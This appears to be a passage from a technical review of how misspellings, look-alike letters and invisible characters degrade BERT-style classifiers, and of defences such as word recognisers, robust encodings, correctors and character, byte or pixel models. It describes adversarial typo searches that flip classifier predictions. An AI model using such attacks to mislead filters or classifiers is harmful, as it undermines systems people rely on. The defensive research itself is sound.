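If fragmentation causes the errors on misspelled text, correcting the spelling before tokenisation should restore a classifier's accuracy. A network that reads characters, bytes or images of the text instead of subword tokens should also be less brittle. Researchers have tested both predictions.

### A word recogniser in front of BERT

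Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, began by measuring how much one chosen edit harms BERT. Their search could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. It did not change very common words, words of fewer than four letters, or the first or last letter of any word. It tried every allowed edit until one changed the prediction.

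BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 90.3% to 45.8% after one edit and to 24.6% after two. Sun and colleagues had measured 69% after one typo, but they searched only the most influential word. People judged that 48 of 50 edited reviews that BERT misclassified still had their original sentiment.

Pruthi and colleagues then put a second network, a word recogniser, in front of the classifier, so that the classifier read the recogniser's output instead of the original text. The recogniser represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order, so "thirlling" and "thrilling" have the same representation. A recurrent network, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, predicts the intended words from these representations. The researchers trained the recogniser on film reviews that they had misspelled at random,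 with the correct words as targets.

The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and needs a rule for handling any other word. The researchers tried passing an unknown word on unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and sending it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,000 words. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Protection | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
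| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Random typos added to the training data | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training (typos that misled BERT) | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spell checker (After the Deadline) | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, "a" for unknown words | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

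The best recogniser recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that BERT lost to one edit, but it lowered accuracy on clean text by two points. Adversarial training recovered about one point. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the difference to the recogniser being trained, like MockingBERT, with the correct answer for every word.

These results show that BERT could classify most of the reviews once it received the right words. They don't show whether fragmentation or unfamiliarity caused the errors, because correcting a review both restores its whole-word tokens and makes it resemble the training text.

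### Fewer inputs for an attacker to choose from

BERT was slightly less accurate under attack with the recogniser that made the fewest mistakes, the version with a second recogniser, than with the version that falls back on "a". When the researchers put a random typo in every word long enough to attack, the version with a second recogniser got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.6% for the version that falls back on "a".

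The explanation is that an attacker can try many misspellings and needs only one that works. Pruthi and colleagues took one word in a sentence, generated all n of its allowed misspellings, and counted how many different inputs u reached the classifier after correction. They defined the recogniser's sensitivity as

S = E[u / n]

where E is the average over sentences. The sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown words passed through unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with "a". A hundred misspellings of a word thus gave an attacker about 30 different inputs to try under one rule and 11 under another. Replacing an unknown word with "a" is usually wrong, but it is wrong in the same way every time.

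This also explains why a simpler recurrent network, with one vector per whole word, withstood the search better than BERT. After one edit it fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, while BERT fell to 45.8%. Nearly every misspelling gave the recurrent network the same unknown token. A version that read single characters fell from 70.3% to 32.6%. Character input avoids fragmentation, but it passes every altered letter to the network, so an attacker can change the input in more ways.

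Replacing unknown words with the neutral word "a" can lower accuracy on clean text in tasks that depend on names. On 200 pairs from MRPC, the paraphrase test, two edits lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 31.0%. Replacing unknown words with "a" raised accuracy after two edits to 82.5%, but accuracy on clean text fell to 84.0% because the recogniser also replaced correctly spelled names. Passing unknown words on unchanged gave 81.5% after two edits and did not lower accuracy on clean text.

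### One code for a word and its typos

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, gave up on finding the intended word. They replaced each word with a code that it may share with similar words, and fine-tuned BERT on the codes. If π(w) is the code of the word w, a sentence of L words becomes

α(x) = [π(x₁), π(x₂), …, π(x_L)]

The string "aet" could be a typo of "at" or of "abet". If the two words have different codes, the program must pick one of them for "aet" and will sometimes pick the wrong one. If they share a code, the choice doesn't matter, but the classifier can no longer tell "at" from "abet".

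Jones and colleagues call the two competing goals stability and fidelity. Let ρ(w) be the frequency of the word w and B(w) the set of codes that w and its typos can receive. Then

Stab = −Σ ρ(w) |B(w)|

Fid = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v_w − μ_w‖²

where v_w is a vector with a 1 for the word w and zeros elsewhere, and μ_w is the average of these vectors, weighted by frequency, over all words that share w's code. One code for the whole vocabulary would maximise stability, but every sentence of the same length would then look the same.

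The fidelity formula penalizes merging a rare word with a common one only slightly. In a vocabulary of two words with frequencies p and 1 − p, giving both the same code lowers Fid from 0 to −2p(1 − p), which is −0.5 if the words are equally common and about −0.02 if one is 99 times as common as the other.

The program starts with a separate code for each of 100,000 common words. It keeps merging groups of words as long as this increases

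γ Fid + (1 − γ) Stab

with γ set to 0.3. Each group's code is its most common member, so pretrained BERT receives an ordinary word. A misspelling gets the code of the most common word it could have come from, and a string that matches nothing becomes a mask.

The researchers allowed one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" then has more than 431 million versions. These versions produce few distinct encodings, so testing every encoding covers every version. If three words in a review can each receive two codes and the others only one, the review has 2³ = 8 encodings. If BERT labels all eight correctly, no allowed combination of typos can change the result. Two thirds of the SST-2 examples had a single encoding.

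The table shows percent accuracy on clean text before each arrow and under typos after it. The second figure is the exact worst case for the robust encodings, but it comes from a limited search for the other systems, so their true worst case may be lower.

| System | SST-2 | MNLI | RTE | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.8 → 8.7 | 84.6 → 0.7 | 71.1 → 1.8 | 86.2 → 6.6 |
| BERT trained with random typos | 92.2 → 17.1 | 83.0 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 1.4 | 83.1 → 12.2 |
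| BERT with word recogniser | 89.6 → 53.2 | 75.9 → 23.0 | 54.9 → 21.3 | 78.2 → 35.3 |
| BERT with robust encodings | 83.1 → 80.7 | 69.1 → 62.8 | 59.2 → 49.8 | 76.1 → 71.3 |

The word recogniser worked fairly well against one or two typos but gave much less protection when every word could contain a typo. With the robust encodings, typos lowered scores by less than five points on average, but the encodings themselves lowered scores on clean text by ten points. On RTE, accuracy under typos was no better than guessing.

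A spam filter that faces deliberate misspellings may gain from this exchange, but for ordinary typing, the ten lost points could easily exceed the damage from the typos. The encodings also replace some over-sensitivity with under-sensitivity, because swapping a word for another with the same code can never affect the prediction.

As the fidelity weight γ rose from 0 on SST-2, accuracy under typos first improved because the classifier could distinguish more words, then fell as more typos received the wrong code.

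The method did even better when an attacker could put a word's inner letters in any order. A search over such scrambles cut BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%, while a version of the encodings designed for them had a worst-case accuracy of 81.4%. Few English words differ only in the order of their inner letters, as Sperduti and Moreo also found, so the program had to merge few words.

### Look-alikes, phonetic spellings and missing spaces

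The recogniser was trained only on swapped, dropped, added and mistyped letters. In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested it on a wider range of changes, mostly from Eger and Benz's benchmark. They measured how well it restored 400 altered sentences, but did not test whether a classifier then labelled them correctly.

Both the recogniser and an ordinary spell checker did poorly on look-alike characters, phonetic spellings and missing spaces. For example, "Two large dogs running in some grass" was altered to "To lorge doog's wronsing in sum grass", and the recogniser only lower-cased the first letter.

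Keller and colleagues built a corrector that combines spelling with context. For each candidate w for an altered word w̃ in the context c, it computes

P(w | w̃, c) ∝ P(w | w̃) · P(w | c)

The first factor is higher when fewer edits separate w from w̃. The second is BERT's prediction for a hidden word in that position. The program works through the sentence repeatedly, so a better guess for one word can improve the guesses for its neighbours. It also considers different word boundaries, which helps with missing spaces.

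For most kinds of change, it restored a larger share of sentences perfectly than the recogniser or the spell checker, by 15 to 35 percentage points, without training on any of the changes. With extra rules for these changes, it restored sentences about as well as paid participants, although people were better at phonetic spellings.

It turned the sentence about the dogs into "two large dogs rolling in the grass". This shows a risk of correcting text from context, because a wrong guess can produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning, and a classifier would have no sign of the error. All three correctors also introduced a few errors into sentences that had none.

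Keller and colleagues did not test robust encodings. A word that contains a Cyrillic letter isn't an allowed typo of any English word, so the encoding would probably replace it with a mask. The experiments on AI-text detectors showed that a conversion table is simpler and more reliable for look-alike letters.

### Characters, bytes and pixels

A developer can build a network that needs no subword tokens, rather than repair the text. *CharacterBERT* changes only the first step of BERT. For each word, a small network slides a window over up to 50 characters and produces one vector of 768 numbers, which BERT's twelve layers process as usual. "Inspird" therefore takes up one position, just like "inspire", and the two words share most of the letter sequences that determine their vectors. A missing or extra space still changes the words that the network receives.

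The model differs from BERT in little besides its input representation, so its lead of about five points on heavily misspelled clinical text is fairly direct evidence that subword tokens make typos more harmful. A lead of that size doesn't rule out other causes.

*ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) adapts T5, a text-generating model, to read bytes instead of words and word pieces, with few other changes. As a result, "inspird" and "inspire" differ in one of seven tokens. The byte version was significantly more robust to noise, which agrees with the result for CANINE, the character-based encoder. However, its sequences are several times longer, which makes training and use slower.

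Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modelling with Pixels*, went further and rendered the text as an image. Their model, PIXEL, reads the image as a row of small patches. In pretraining, it predicts the pixels of hidden patches, whereas BERT predicts hidden tokens. PIXEL has 86 million parameters and was pretrained on the same English text as BERT. They found it more robust than BERT to spelling changes, but slightly weaker on languages written in the Latin alphabet.

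Reading text as an image has an obvious advantage when letters are replaced with look-alikes. *MIXAR* (2026) describes a text-generating model that also reads images. Replacing every letter that had a close look-alike changed almost all the characters in the stored text but barely changed the image. The model's accuracy on two reading tests fell more slowly than that of a tokeniser-based model trained on the same text. The researchers used only characters that their fonts draw as true look-alikes, which favours a model that reads images. Invisible characters should also have little effect on such a model, provided the program that draws the text leaves no gap for them.

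### PIXEL and BERT on misspelled text

*Beyond Clean Accuracy* compares PIXEL with BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 24,000 clean examples, then tested them all on the same misspelled texts. Zhao and colleagues' program, which imitates human typing, generated the typos. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Model | Clean | 5% typos | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
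| SST-2 | BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| SST-2 | PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| MNLI | BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| MNLI | PIXEL | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |

At a typo rate of 40%, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on SST-2 and 23.7% on MNLI, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. The typos broke words into more pieces, which lengthened BERT's input by about 30%. PIXEL's input became about 1% shorter.

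Dividing by clean accuracy makes a weak model look more robust than it is, because part of its accuracy comes from guessing, which typos don't affect. A very small version of PIXEL scored 36.4% on MNLI without typos and 36.0% with them, but it was barely better than guessing in either case. If we count only accuracy above guessing, the full-sized PIXEL still lost much less than BERT, with losses of 8% versus 44% on SST-2 and 15% versus 42% on MNLI.

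PIXEL's advantage over BERT is small in absolute terms. It scored higher than BERT only on SST-2 at the highest typo rate, and the two were level on MNLI at that rate. RoBERTa scored higher than PIXEL at every typo rate on both tasks, so it would be the better choice for misspelled English.

RoBERTa's result also complicates the tokenisation explanation, because it lost 7.8 points on SST-2 while BERT lost 18.8, although both use subword tokens. RoBERTa did hardly any better than BERT with misspelled adjectives and chosen typos. The wider gap here suggests that RoBERTa makes better use of the intact words in a sentence, perhaps because of its longer pretraining, but its tokeniser also differs from BERT's.

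### Why PIXEL is harder to fine-tune

The researchers also fine-tuned BERT and PIXEL on MNLI with six learning rates and ten random seeds per rate. All 60 BERT runs succeeded, but only 33 of the 60 PIXEL runs did. Nine of the ten PIXEL runs succeeded at a learning rate of 0.00004, but none did at 0.00005. In a longer experiment, PIXEL typically reached its best accuracy after 21 passes over the data and BERT after three.

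PIXEL also needed more labelled examples than BERT. With 2,000 SST-2 examples, PIXEL reached 65.9% and BERT 89.9%. With 8,000, PIXEL reached 77.9% and BERT 91.9%.

The cause seems to lie partly in what the encoder learned in pretraining. When the researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained only an output layer, BERT reached 86.1% on SST-2 and PIXEL reached 66.7%. They also repeated MNLI training with two random seeds with which PIXEL had failed to learn the task. One of ten runs succeeded when starting from the original weights, and all ten succeeded when the researchers first fine-tuned the encoder to recognise paraphrases.

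PIXEL differs from BERT in its design and pretraining objective as well as its input, and its developers say their comparison doesn't isolate the cause of its robustness. PIXEL learns by filling in missing pixels, which may teach a network less about meaning than filling in missing words.

### One model design with fourteen tokenisers

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the tokeniser. They trained fourteen text-generating models, each with about a billion parameters. They gave every model the same design, the same number of training steps, and the same collection of documents in the same order. Where two vocabularies shared an entry, its vector started with the same values in both models.

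The models each trained on about 100 billion tokens but on different amounts of text, such as 100 GB with the byte tokeniser from ByT5 and 477 GB with the tokeniser from XGLM, a multilingual model. When Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on identical text, their average robustness hardly changed, but all four use subwords, so this check doesn't cover the byte model. The tokenisers also differ in several ways at once, including vocabulary size, splitting method and clean-up.

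The test had 40 easy multiple-choice questions per language, such as how many continents there are on Earth. Native speakers rewrote these questions in various ways. The table shows how much accuracy each model lost as a percentage of its accuracy on the clean questions, so a negative number means accuracy rose. A difference of a few points may come down to one or two questions. The questions were in English except in the column for zero-width characters, which used Chinese.

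| Tokeniser | Typos | Keyboard slips | Look-alikes | Zero-width characters | Added accents | Full-width letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT (WordPiece) | 11 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 64 | 73 |
| GPT-2 (RoBERTa's type) | 18 | 20 | 13 | 13 | 52 | 59 |
| XGLM (SentencePiece with NFKC) | 11 | 18 | 3 | 3 | 63 | 7 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 17 | 19 | 6 | −11 | 61 | 54 |
| TokenMonster | 8 | 22 | 9 | −6 | 60 | 62 |
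| Average of all fourteen | 15 | 18 | 11 | −1 | 60 | 57 |

The tokenisers' clean-up rules explain the clearest differences in the results. Zero-width characters caused no performance loss in Chinese with multilingual BERT's tokeniser, which deletes them, but a 13% loss with GPT-2's, which keeps them. Full-width letters caused only a 7% loss with XGLM's tokeniser, because it applies NFKC normalisation, and a loss of more than half with the others in the table. Accents on English letters caused large losses with every tokeniser, and none of the fourteen appears to remove accents as uncased BERT's does.

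In Farsi, zero-width characters reduce performance by 9% with multilingual BERT's tokeniser, even though the tokeniser deletes them. Farsi spelling uses some of these characters, so deleting them can fuse words.

Wrong accents in Italian, such as é for è, reduce performance by only 10% on average. They affect far fewer letters than the English test, which adds diacritical marks to most letters.

For ordinary typos, the tokeniser mattered much less. Over all the English character noise, including scanning errors and look-alike characters, the loss was 14% with both ByT5's and GPT-2's tokenisers. If fragmentation were the main cause, the byte model should have done clearly better. It had a small advantage on noise in other languages and on common English spelling mistakes, where it lost 6% against an average of 14%. Its tokeniser produces 4.4 tokens per English word, while multilingual BERT's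 produces 1.15. Since attention compares every pair of tokens, the byte model makes about 15 times as many comparisons.

TokenMonster was the most robust tokeniser on average but the least accurate on unaltered questions. Its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries, and it looks ahead before splitting text. It also gives a word the same tokens in more situations, such as with and without a capital letter, and Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains its robustness.

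They conclude that the tokeniser influences robustness more than model size does. That holds for the average over all their changes, but not clearly for typos. Among models with the same tokeniser, the loss from English noise fell from 20% at 300 million parameters to 15% at one billion and 9% at seven billion. Across the fourteen tokenisers, the loss ranged from 10% to 19%, about the same spread.

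These percentages don't apply to a BERT classifier, because none of these models is a fine-tuned encoder. Without training on labelled examples, each model picked the answer to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

Altıntaş and colleagues also point to two existing models, ByT5 and the subword model mT5, that share a design and training data. Such pairs, the Altıntaş suite and *CharacterBERT* are the best evidence on the tokeniser's own effect, and they suggest that it is real but moderate for ordinary typos. PIXEL and *MIXAR* also change the pretraining objective, so their robustness is weaker evidence about tokenisation.

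### Why these repairs leave word order alone

A word recogniser has nothing to correct in a shuffled sentence, because every word is spelled correctly. It returns the same words in their new order. Robust encodings behave in the same way because they encode each word separately. If σ is a reordering of the words,

α(σ(x)) = σ(α(x))

so the classifier receives the same codes in a new order and can treat them just as it treats reordered words. Jones and colleagues say themselves that changes to sentence structure are harder to combine with their method.

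A corrector for word order would also have to infer which order the writer intended. A program can detect that "inspird" isn't a word and look for the nearest one, but "flights from Florida to New York" is already a valid phrase, and changing it to "flights from New York to Florida" would introduce an error.

Character, byte and pixel models receive word order, as BERT does, but how they learn to use it depends on the labelled examples. PIXEL reached 89.1% on the English part of PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, after fine-tuning on 49,401 sentence pairs whose labels often depend on word order. BERT reached 93.6%.
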